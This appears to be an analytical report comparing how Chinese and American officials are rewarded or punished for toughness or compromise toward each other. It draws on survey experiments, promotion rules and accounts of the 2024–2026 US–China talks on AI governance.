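In March 2021 Chinese consumers boycotted H&M, Nike and other brands that had distanced themselves from Xinjiang cotton. The People's Daily led the campaign, and posts under its hashtag supporting the cotton received 6 billion views by the end of the month. Fu drew a picture of slaves in American cotton fields, but official accounts did little to promote it. Zhao kept to formulaic statements and shared a picture of Xinjiang's scenery. Sullivan and Wang infer that someone senior had decided to tightly control a sensitive subject. If so, the leadership can stop the exchange between diplomats and nationalists when it wants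 to.

Popularity with nationalists does not protect an official account that goes too far. During India's worst Covid-19 outbreak, a party law-enforcement body posted a picture of a Chinese rocket launch next to an Indian funeral pyre, with a caption about both countries lighting fires. Censors soon removed it, although a well-known nationalist professor defended it.

These cases show where Zhao got some of his material, but not whether he would have been milder without it. They also all involve Zhao, the most famous wolf warrior, who was probably more responsive to online nationalists than his colleagues were. Lim and colleagues' dates for when the ministry's tone changed also fit party intervention better than nationalism. Online nationalists may have had more influence on what diplomats said than on how harsh they were.

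### The audience at home

Camille Brugier, a researcher at the French defence ministry's institute IRSEM, asks in *"Wolf warrior" diplomacy* (2021) why the party tolerated harsh language even though it made China less popular abroad. Researchers at Yale had found, for example, that friendly Chinese messages improved Indians' view of China and aggressive ones tended to damage it. Brugier concludes that the language is really meant to make the party look legitimate to Chinese people at home and overseas.

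The best evidence for this is that many Chinese people see the quarrels. China blocks Twitter, but users translate diplomats' tweets and circulate them on Weibo and WeChat, and state television discusses them. In January 2021 the People's Daily ran a Weibo campaign with quotations from Zhao and Hua Chunying that blamed an American military laboratory for Covid-19. Brugier also points to diplomats' remarks about the "century of humiliation", the period from 1840 to 1949 when foreign powers invaded China and took territory. Few Westerners know the phrase, but Chinese schools have taught the story intensively since 1991. Diplomats also separate "us" from "them" by insisting that Westerners do not understand China.

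Brugier is probably right that the party wants Chinese people to see its diplomats fighting back. The argument that their language was meant for a domestic audience because it failed abroad is weaker. Beijing may have wanted foreign critics to fear it rather than like it, or diplomats may have over-complied with vague orders while nobody told Xi about the damage. Even if the language was meant for Chinese people, it may not have improved their opinion of the party. Survey experiments are a better way to find out whether it did.

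### Experiments on backing down

An audience cost is the approval a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. Researchers measure it by randomly giving people different versions of the same crisis. In one version the government does nothing, and in another it makes a threat and then does nothing. As a hypothetical example, if 60 per cent of the first group approved of the government and 45 per cent of the second did, the empty threat would have lowered approval by 15 points.

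The political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two such experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding people of selected recent events. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, they found that people disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. The respondents were internet users surveyed between October 2015 and March 2016, according to Weiss's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (2016). Reminding them of China's humiliation by foreign powers also made them more likely to approve of the government's foreign policy.

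Li and Chen (2018) ran similar experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Empty threats and broken commitments both drew substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. This fits Weiss and Dafoe's results if people dislike the government failing to keep a specific promise. A spokesman who wants approval should therefore be harsh about the other country and vague about what China will do. The ministry's statements in its harsh period mostly fit this pattern.

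The finding about commitments also implies that Beijing could lose approval by breaking a public promise to a foreign government, so public opinion could help hold an agreement together.

*Can China Back Down?* by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2017) examines how a Chinese leader could back down with the least public disapproval. In 2015, respondents read about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which the government gave different reasons for not using force. Four approaches made backing down more acceptable: threatening economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, pointing to the economic costs of war, and accepting United Nations mediation. Giving way to American military threats did not help and may have made people more hostile.

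That exception may be the most important result for dealings with Washington. A concession could do a Chinese leader little harm if he can present it as good for China's economy, but much more if Chinese people see it as surrender to American pressure. American officials influence how a concession is seen, because they decide whether to boast about having forced it. When an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, Weiss similarly advised Washington to give the ruling as little publicity as possible.

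These experiments are about ten years old and used imaginary crises, which people may react to more mildly than real ones. The experiments also measured approval of the government as a whole, not of a particular ambassador or negotiator, so they cannot show that such an official would suffer for making a concession.

### What Chinese people think of the United States

Recent surveys find considerable hostility toward the United States, but also that opinion can change within months. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reported a telephone survey of 1,002 people between April and June 2025. The two governments announced a tariff truce on 12 May, midway through the survey. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reported a pilot survey of 1,428 people that summer and a full survey of 2,506 that ended on 1 January 2026.

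| View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is a friend to China | 13% before the May 2025 truce | 20% after it |
| China should mainly pursue friendly cooperation with the United States | 18% before the truce | 28% after it |
| The United States threatens China's national security | 61% in July–August 2025 | 73% in October 2025–January 2026 |

About half of the telephone interviews seem to have taken place before the truce. With groups of that size, chance would rarely produce changes as large as 7 and 10 points. More people wanted to cooperate with the United States after the truce, and there was no sign of a backlash against it, though it did not make Chinese people fond of America.

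*Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if this harmed its own economy. Only 5 per cent expected China to make great concessions. Asked how China should respond to American restrictions on chip exports, 40 per cent chose limits on rare earth exports, 35 per cent chose investment in China's own chip industry, and 4 per cent chose negotiation. All the answers to this question together add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had to pick one. Someone who picked rare earth controls might still welcome talks, perhaps after the controls had given China more leverage. The survey also found that 57 per cent expected a balanced trade agreement and 68 per cent thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation.

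Even on territory, Chinese opinion is less rigid than online nationalism suggests. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, asked about backing down from China's claim to Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims. If Manila reduced its military cooperation with the United States and removed missiles that could reach Beijing, 43 per cent would accept backing down and 39 per cent would not. If Manila instead supported Beijing's position on Taiwan, 38 per cent would accept it and 45 per cent would not. Both conditions would require major concessions from Manila, but many Chinese people evidently judge a concession by what China gets in return.

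### Whether opinion ties the leadership's hands

Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes. That may be true, but the claim also helps Chinese negotiators ask for better terms, because they can say the public would never accept the ones on offer. The leadership's behavior when it wants to compromise is a better test of whether nationalism limits it.

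The Chinese government rejected the 2016 tribunal ruling on the South China Sea in advance, but censors removed calls for war and state media told WeChat users that the best response was to ignore the ruling. Police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing, and no protests took place there. Frances Yaping Wang, who has studied 19 of China's territorial crises, argues that the media campaign was meant to calm militant opinion and prepare for a moderate policy, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Lecture by Frances Yaping Wang* (2018). Foreigners who heard only the angry rhetoric could easily have thought the campaign was meant to stir up the public and prepare for an aggressive policy.

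The government's control over nationalist opinion is limited, and its efforts to shape opinion can hurt it. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval of the government dipped after American warships sailed through the South China Sea in October 2015 and January 2016. State media had publicised and denounced these patrols, so the government's own coverage was partly responsible for the dip. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that nationalist protests are risky for the state and politically damaging to repress. Allowing them can therefore show foreigners that the leadership would find it hard to back down. But because the leadership can decide whether to allow protests, it also has some choice about how much public opinion constrains it.

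Censorship also distorts officials' view of public opinion. Under Xi, the authorities have closed websites and silenced or jailed liberal commentators, which leaves nationalists dominant online. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes research that found a silent majority in favour of economic reform and political liberalism. Weiss found that in surveys, internet users and elites are more hawkish than ordinary citizens. An official who judges the public mood from Weibo and conversations with colleagues will probably underestimate support for compromise.

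Survey answers may also be guarded. People afraid to contradict the party may have sounded hostile during the tariff war and friendlier after the truce because the official line had changed. If so, the change in May 2025 is weaker evidence of their private views. It would still mean that few people were willing to criticise the truce to a stranger on the telephone, and resentment that people are afraid to express does little to constrain Xi, at least in the short run.

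Beijing's warmer approach to Washington in 2026 would be a harder test of whether nationalist opinion constrains the leadership. The Carter Center's fieldwork ended months before the summit in May, and no later survey seems to have asked Chinese people about the shift. An absence of protests would be weak evidence that the public accepted it, since the police can prevent them. The leadership's decision to continue, and to agree a further arrangement with Washington in September, is more informative. If there was a backlash, it was not strong enough to stop Xi, though he may also have avoided concessions that would have provoked one.

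### Xi and the officials below him

The evidence suggests that public opinion makes some concessions politically riskier for Xi but rarely rules them out. He can time the announcement of a concession, choose how to justify it, and have the media prepare the public. An official in the foreign or commerce ministry has none of these powers. If nationalists accuse him of selling out the country, he depends on his superiors to defend him, and they may find it easier to blame him.

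In the model of concessions above, a public outcry increases L, the official's loss if a concession fails. Suppose he gains 1 from a success and loses 4 from a quiet failure, but 9 from one that causes an outcry. If he expects failure to cause an outcry, he needs a 90 per cent chance of success before backing the concession, instead of 80 per cent. He may require 90 per cent even if an outcry is unlikely, because he cannot control the censors and may overestimate how nationalist the public is.

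Public opinion could make Chinese officials more rigid than Xi Jinping himself, especially before he has taken a position. Once Xi has publicly endorsed a negotiation, anyone who calls the negotiators traitors online is also criticising him, so censors have a good reason to delete the post. An official who suggests the same compromise before Xi has endorsed talks doesn't have that protection.

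## Whether American officials face the same incentives

Xi can endorse a compromise and have censors delete criticism of it, but an American president cannot censor critics. American officials answer to Congress and the press as well as the president, and later perhaps to a president from the other party. They have more ways than Chinese officials to recover from being accused of softness, but more people are free to accuse them.

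### Loyalty in the promotion rules

Most American diplomats belong to the Foreign Service, a career corps in which selection boards judge officers against written criteria. GAO's audit *Foreign Service Promotions* found that the State Department had generally followed its rules for these boards but had not fully documented doing so. Outsiders know much less about how China's foreign ministry assesses its diplomats.

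In July 2025 the State Department added "fidelity" to the criteria. Officers must now align themselves and their teams "quickly and completely" with the administration's priorities and resolve uncertainty "on the side of fidelity" to its leaders, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Changes Core Precepts* (2025). A senior official told Fox News it was "unbelievable" that fidelity was not already a criterion.

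The fidelity requirement resembles the Chinese Communist Party's 2019 rule on fighting spirit, since both make an attitude a condition of promotion. But fidelity implies no particular attitude toward China. It gives diplomats a reason to sound harsh when the president wants a trade war and friendly if he then wants a deal. The instruction about uncertainty could also lead to over-compliance in Washington, since an officer who is unsure what the president wants may find it safer to do too much than too little.

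The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, publicly attacked the new criteria, saying the State Department would now judge officers by "their willingness to bend to political winds". AFSA's *Fidelity, Dissent, and Hypocrisy* adds that many diplomats took the word "fidelity" as a sign that the department no longer trusted its career staff. Chinese diplomats have no independent union that could publish such a complaint.

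It is harder to tell whether loyalty now decides who gets promoted. Defense One's *The State Department laid them off, then it promoted them* (2025) reported that at least 10 diplomats were promoted after receiving layoff notices in July 2025, so promotions and dismissals evidently followed different criteria. But by October 2026, nine current and former employees had told the Washington Sun that the administration was forcing out the most senior career diplomats and promoting people it considered more loyal, according to Raw Story's *Ex-diplomats warn of looming crisis* (2026).

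None of these accounts describes an official who lost his job for being soft on China. But David Feith, who favoured tough limits on Chinese access to technology, reportedly lost his in April 2025, when President Trump removed several members of the National Security Council staff after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty.

### Why presidents appoint hawks

Political appointees have more influence on policy than career diplomats, and a hawkish reputation may help them get jobs. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders explained why at the launch of her book on American decisions about war (Brookings, *The Insiders' Game*, 2024). Voters can punish a president only every few years and rarely vote on foreign policy. Members of Congress, generals and senior officials can cause trouble at any time, so the president bargains with them, sometimes over promotions and careers.

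Saunders thinks this bargaining makes American decisions more hawkish, even when the people involved have no special liking for war. Democrats have feared the label of "weak dove" since 1949, when Republicans asked who had "lost" China to the Communists. Democratic presidents therefore often appoint hawks or Republicans to protect themselves, and then have to listen to these appointees. Republican presidents have less need to appoint doves. They can also win doves' support for a war with fairly small concessions, such as asking Congress or the United Nations to authorise it. A Democratic president who wants to stay out of a war needs a well-known hawk's support, and the hawk can demand much more in return.

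If Saunders is right, hawks can find work in administrations of both parties, while doves have less to offer a president they disagree with. No one has established as clear an account of how firmness could help a Chinese diplomat's career. But Saunders was explaining decisions to use force, and she did not test whether hawkish officials get more jobs than similar doves.

A Chinese official who wants to compromise needs political cover from Xi, while a dovish American president may need it from a hawkish subordinate. That subordinate's endorsement is most useful if they could have refused to give it. In a formal model of how leaders choose foreign policy appointees, Malis (2023) therefore treats an appointee's willingness to criticise the leader in public as separate from hawkishness.

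Hawkish appointees seem to affect decisions. Political scientists collected records of 2,685 meetings at which presidents and their advisers discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. They used the backgrounds and professional experience of more than 1,100 participants to estimate how hawkish each one was, and classified 702 decisions about adversaries as confrontational and 248 as cooperative. When advisers were weighted by how much they spoke, the expected number of confrontational decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of advisers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, though eight presidents are too few to settle that.

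The same records are some evidence against a purely careerist explanation. Participants at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend confrontation than those at the 20th. If everyone had been acting tough to advance their careers, the doves should have sounded more like the hawks. Most advisers apparently gave the advice one would expect from their backgrounds.

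Advice can also lean toward confrontation for reasons unrelated to ambition. Schub, in *Informing the Leader*, points out that officials can often observe an adversary's forces directly but have to guess at its domestic politics. A defence official can therefore speak with more certainty about Chinese missiles than a diplomat can about Chinese intentions, and may be more persuasive. Three large experiments also found that groups, with or without a leader, are as prone as individuals to psychological biases that raise the risk of conflict. Both problems probably affect meetings in Beijing too.

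### Suspicion of people who know China

In the early 1950s the State Department forced out several of its China specialists after politicians blamed them for the Communist victory. The department's more recent controls are milder and mostly concern security, but they still make ties to China a risk to a diplomat's career.

Until 2023 the State Department could bar employees from working in a particular country, or on issues related to it, by attaching an assignment restriction to their security clearances. Asada's *A Decade-Long Campaign to Reform Assignment Restriction Programs* reports that more than 2,000 restrictions were in force in 2020, covering China and other countries. The department later lifted over 60 per cent of them, but Asian Americans were still three times as likely as white colleagues to have one. Andy Kim, a former department employee who entered Congress, said that his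 restriction felt like a signal that "they didn't trust me fully".

In a 2020 survey by the department's Asian American employee association, 70 per cent of respondents thought the process was biased and 41 per cent thought it contained errors, according to KEYT's *Asian American diplomats say discrimination holds them back*. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The department's own figures are harder to dismiss. In 2012 Asian Americans made up 6.61 per cent of the Foreign Service's lower and middle ranks but only 2.36 per cent of its senior ranks. Restrictions and differences in when people joined could each have contributed to the gap.

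The United States reformed these restrictions in a way that is hard to imagine in China. A young diplomat, Michael Young, complained about them to The Washington Post in 2013. Asada, then an official of the diplomats' union, and his colleagues took the matter to Congress, which in 2016 passed a law giving employees a right to appeal and strengthened it in 2021 and 2023. In March 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the department would issue no new restrictions, in a message quoted in *State Department ends assignment restrictions policy*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Only 636 restrictions remained by then.

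Officials still faced suspicion after the restrictions ended. The department kept a separate review of employees going to posts where foreign spies are especially active. The failure rate rose from 0.4 per cent in 2010 (three of 700 people) to 2.3 per cent in 2022 (nine of 391). When The New York Times investigated the treatment of Asian American officials in 2024, several declined to speak because they feared for their clearances or assignments.

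Politicians can apply pressure more directly. Ambassadors need the Senate's approval, and a single senator can delay a nomination. In November 2021 Marco Rubio, then a senator and later secretary of state, held up Nicholas Burns's nomination as ambassador to Beijing, saying that Burns's career showed a failure to understand the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate confirmed Burns a month later by 75 votes to 18. The accusation did him little harm, but a nominee who expects a similar accusation has a reason to sound tough on China at the confirmation hearing.

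Burns banned American government staff in China from romantic or sexual relationships with Chinese citizens in January 2025, as he was leaving Beijing. The Korea Times' *US bans government personnel in China from romantic or sexual relations* (2025), an Associated Press report, says the ban also covered family members and contractors with security clearances. Anyone who broke it had to leave China immediately, though people already in such relationships could apply for an exemption. Two people familiar with the policy said discussions had begun after members of Congress complained to Burns that the existing limits were too weak.

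China's foreign ministry has a similar ban. Neither ban necessarily reflects a wish to look tough. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, said that there had been at least two publicised cases of Chinese agents seducing American diplomats in China, and that Chinese intelligence also pressures ordinary citizens who know Americans. Congress may have demanded a stricter rule because it was politically attractive, because the danger was real, or both.

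The two systems differ greatly in the jobs open to officials after they leave government. In February 2025, the month after he left Beijing, Burns rejoined a consultancy, The Cohen Group, as vice chair. In the model above, a good job outside government that cut an official's loss from 9 to 3 would lower the chance of success he requires before making a concession from 90 to 75 per cent. A Chinese official expelled by the party has no comparable alternative, since the party controls government careers and influences many private ones.

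### How American voters judge hawks and doves

Jessica Weeks and Michaela Mattes tested whether American voters punish leaders for conciliation toward China (*Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*, Good Authority, 2020). In 2017, they asked 1,200 American adults to read about an imaginary president who was in a dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions he withdrew American troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

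In the survey reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), a conciliatory gesture toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, and the dove much more. If China's response was friendly, they still penalized the dove but approved more of the hawk. They trusted the hawk's judgement more because they did not think he would make peace for its own sake, and they came to see him as more moderate than they had thought. Mattes and Weeks conclude that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

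This is much better evidence that softness is politically damaging than anything available for Chinese diplomats, but it is about presidents. Voters do not choose assistant secretaries and have rarely heard of them. Public anger hurts an American negotiator's career mainly if the president or a senator blames him, much as it hurts a Chinese negotiator's if his superiors do. The experiment also measured approval on a single issue, and Saunders's point that Americans rarely base their votes on foreign policy suggests that softness would hurt a president less at an election.

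### The case for a mirror image

Saunders complained in Democracy Paradox's *The Last Episode* (2024) that scholars have often compared autocratic elites with democratic voters. She recommends comparing elites in both systems. On that comparison, an American appointee has a good deal in common with a Chinese vice-minister. Each depends on a few powerful people and can be hurt by an accusation of softness that is hard to disprove. Each can also benefit from being seen as firm long before anyone knows whether the firmness worked.

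Officials in both countries can be harsh in public and compromise in private. Scott Bessent agreed to the 2025 trade truce in the same month he called China's negotiator "unhinged". Like Yang Jiechi after the aircraft collision of 2001, he does not seem to have suffered politically at home for either the insult or the compromise.

The most important differences are in what happens after someone accuses an official of being soft. An American official can respond in a newspaper, appeal against a security decision, or take another job and wait for an election. Speaking out is still much easier for those who have already left government. The Foreign Service Journal's *Former Senior Diplomats Speak Out for Foreign Students* (2026) reports that more than 80 former officials and ambassadors signed a public letter in November 2025 criticising Rubio's treatment of foreign students.

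Openness can also make compromise riskier for officials. A rival party can campaign against a concession and, if it wins control of Congress, call the officials responsible to testify. Chinese officials don't have to plan for a hostile legislature. WDBO's *State Department sees high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress* (2026) reported that a number of senior State Department officials had left in recent months, before Democrats take control in January 2027. The timing doesn't prove that they feared hearings.

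A Chinese official is therefore probably in more danger than an American before his leader endorses a compromise, and in less danger afterwards, unless the leader changes his mind. The president's endorsement reduces the American official's risk but does not remove it.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, gives a strong reason not to apply American findings to China. He argues that ending a rivalry requires a leader who wants peace and can also deliver it at home. Doves want peace more, but hawks can more easily win support for it, because voters, who know less about foreign affairs than the leader does, assume that a hawk would compromise only if necessary. Elections make that support valuable. Without them, a dove can act on his preferences, so Goldfien expects hawks to be the better peacemakers in democracies and doves in autocracies.

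He tests this on two cases. Ronald Reagan, an anti-communist hawk, ended the Cold War with Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove who faced no competitive election. Menachem Begin's reputation as a hardliner helped persuade Israelis to return the Sinai to Egypt. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, continued the talks even though several of his foreign ministers and aides resigned. Begin and Sadat each saw the other's reputation as useful. Sadat thought that a strong Israeli leader could deliver an agreement, and the Israelis came to believe that Sadat sincerely wanted one.

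Two successes cannot show how often each kind of leader succeeds, especially since both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. Nixon's opening to China fits this pattern less well, since few people would call Mao a dove. Goldfien also argues that a dictator who answers to powerful colleagues gains little from a hawkish reputation, because they are as well informed as he is and don't need that signal. But colleagues could oppose a concession because it threatened their budgets or status, and a hawkish leader might overrule them more easily because they could not call him soft.

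If Goldfien is broadly right, an American politician who hopes to make an agreement with China one day has a reason to build a hawkish record first. A Chinese official would gain less from doing so, because Xi doesn't need a hawk to win support for an agreement. Goldfien writes about leaders, though, so applying the argument to their subordinates is only an inference.

The evidence is also hard to compare because researchers have measured different things in the two countries.

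| Part of the explanation | Main evidence on China | Main evidence on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Xi's speeches, party rules and the changing tone of press conferences | Written promotion criteria |
| Rewards | Careers of 1,357 senior diplomats | Advice and decisions at 2,685 meetings, 1947–1988 |
| Penalties | Removals of senior officials, mostly for corruption or factional politics | Security restrictions, layoffs and delayed nominations |
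| Public opinion | Approval of a government that backs down from a threat | Approval of a hawkish or dovish president who withdraws troops |

The rows on rewards are the least comparable. The Chinese data cover promotions but not what diplomats advised, while the American data cover advice but not its effect on careers. Showing that one system rewards toughness more would require both kinds of data for both countries. The public opinion experiments are more comparable, but the Chinese ones did not vary whether the leader was a hawk or a dove, so they cannot show whether Xi benefits from the advantage hawks have.

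### How each side's hawks help the other's

An official who sounds tough to advance his career also gives foreigners a reason to distrust his government. When a Chinese diplomat insults Americans, a hawk in Washington can quote him as proof that Beijing is hostile. If Congress responds with a new restriction, a hawk in Beijing can cite it as proof of American containment. Neither official has to intend this, and each may believe he is only reacting.

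Experiments have measured parts of this cycle. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks ran a follow-up with 1,455 respondents in the United States. Respondents were less supportive of reconciling with a foreign hawk than with a foreign dove, because they doubted that a hawk would honour the agreement. In another experiment, in 2021, Americans read about a Russian leader who closed one of seven military bases in the Arctic. About 30 per cent wanted to close American bases in return if he was a hawk, and 16 percentage points more if he was a dove. When Russia was the stronger power in the region, only 17 per cent wanted to reciprocate a hawk's closure, and a dovish reputation made almost no difference.

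These results suggest that a hawkish reputation makes it harder for the other side to accept an offer, but they cover only American reactions. Respondents also read that the leader preferred military solutions, which is much more alarming than rude language from a spokesman. An experiment by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager is more relevant to the effect of language. *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion* (McManus 2024) says the experiment examined how an adversary's rhetoric affects public approval of the outcome of a dispute.

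None of these experiments followed the whole cycle from Beijing to Washington and back. The cycle's strength would depend on how much each government reacts to the other. Suppose that each responds to every extra point of harshness from the other with b points of its own, and that some outside event makes one of them 10 points harsher. Once the reactions settle, that government will be 10/(1 − b²) points harsher than before, and the other b times as much. If b is 0.5, the increases are about 13 and 7 points. If b is 0.9, they are about 53 and 47. The numbers are invented, but they show why moderately sensitive governments might barely notice the cycle, while very sensitive ones could escalate their rhetoric until it causes a crisis.

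A researcher could try to estimate b by scoring American press briefings the way Lim and colleagues scored Chinese ones, then checking whether changes on one side regularly follow changes on the other. Events that provoke both governments at once, such as a crisis over Taiwan, would make this difficult. The two governments probably also react differently. If Xi sets the ministry's tone according to what he wants from Washington, American insults may affect that tone less than Chinese insults affect Congress.

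The cycle can also run in the other direction. Han reviews research finding that a rival's positive response to a peace initiative makes citizens more willing to support conciliation and strengthens moderate leaders. The rise in Chinese support for cooperation with the United States after the tariff truce of May 2025 fits this finding. But tariffs, state media coverage and the official line all changed at about the same time, so the survey cannot show how much of the rise was a response to American restraint.

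## What the US–China AI talks have produced

The US and Chinese governments grew friendlier in 2026, and AI was one of the subjects they agreed to discuss. Their officials have held at least two rounds of talks on AI since 2024, and their presidents have raised it at four summits. They have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that each government should be able to warn the other of a serious AI incident. They have not publicly agreed on any limits on what AI companies in either country may build.

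### Geneva, May 2024

After Joe Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in 2023, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. They held only one round while Biden was president, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator supported it.

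The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Scott Singer studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His account fits what is known about who was in charge, but it leaves out the Chinese technical ministries, which also sent people.

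At the meeting, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially on chips. The Americans did not offer to relax those restrictions in return for Chinese safety commitments, an exchange that Singer calls "chips for safety" and thinks Washington should keep rejecting. They also did not endorse China's view that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Both described the talks as constructive and said they wanted to continue, but neither offered anything more.

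### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi last met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Biden and Xi also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a CCTV News programme on Chinese state television.

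The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the use of AI in the systems that detect an attack or carry orders. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in those systems would be unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and more detailed controls instead, and to bring in Russia, Britain and France. Both presidents probably gave up little by making the statement, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

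It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear agreement. The talks produced it, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Singer thinks they failed to deliver meaningful progress. Officials may have done preparatory work in Geneva, but the agreement is a single sentence, which the presidents could have negotiated in other ways. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for almost two years.

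### The Beijing summit, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI, but he gave no agenda. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account came from television interviews.

In those interviews, Trump expressed mixed views on AI guardrails, or safety limits. He told Fox News that he had discussed them with Xi and wanted some, but that they were hard to impose "when we are competing with each other". He also said the United States was far ahead of China in AI.

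Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He had just described a sudden jump in the power of American models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. The aisafetychina newsletter reported that he counted the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable.

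Chinese officials may have wanted a broader agenda. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. This could cover much more than keeping models away from terrorists and criminals, but Xie did not propose specific measures.

### Preparations over the summer

Choosing the delegations took longer than Bessent had expected. Beijing reportedly suggested Liao Min, a vice finance minister, as his counterpart. In July, Quartz (2026) said Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, citing a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. One source said China would spend the next month consulting internally on which ministries to send.

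Reuters also reported that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. This would have been a considerable change from Geneva, where diplomats had led the Chinese delegation and pressed the Americans on export controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the first meeting to achieve little beyond agreeing on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

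Meanwhile, both governments were considering restrictions they could impose unilaterally. Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, but at a conference in Shanghai that month Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. That position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, because a government cannot control who uses a model once its developer has released it.

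### New York, 20 September 2026

US and Chinese officials held a round of AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of a trade meeting. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economic relations with the United States, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York on 20 September. A short Xinhua report, which China Daily reprinted as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence and gives no details of the AI discussions.

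Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman called the New York discussion the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Geneva was the first official dialogue overall, but the phrase shows that Beijing regarded New York as a formal round. A few days after that, both governments referred to the "next" exchange. The New York discussion took place about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, more than twice the upper end of Bessent's estimate.

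The published accounts name only He, Bessent and Greer. Other officials may have joined them, but no public account shows that China got the technical talks it reportedly wanted. The best-documented American aim was the incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of serious AI incidents. Bessent focused on it that weekend, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

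Economic officials had by then replaced the diplomats and security officials who led both delegations in Geneva. He Lifeng, like Bessent, had not made his career in diplomacy, so the findings about Chinese diplomats may not apply to him.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump played down the prospect of new AI safeguards. He wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Reuters later reported that he took this position because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

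Xi took a somewhat different position. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the talks, he said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. He said humans must keep control of it. He also said each country should develop its strengths instead of putting up defences against the other, which may have been a polite complaint about American chip controls.

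But Xi did not ask for binding limits on AI companies, at least in the published readout. Trump may have been right that neither leader wanted such limits, though he was wrong if he meant that China had nothing to add. The readout also quotes Xi as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended with He Lifeng and Cai Qi, a member of the party's top leadership.

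The two governments published the results over the next two days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts, which differ in only a few words.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
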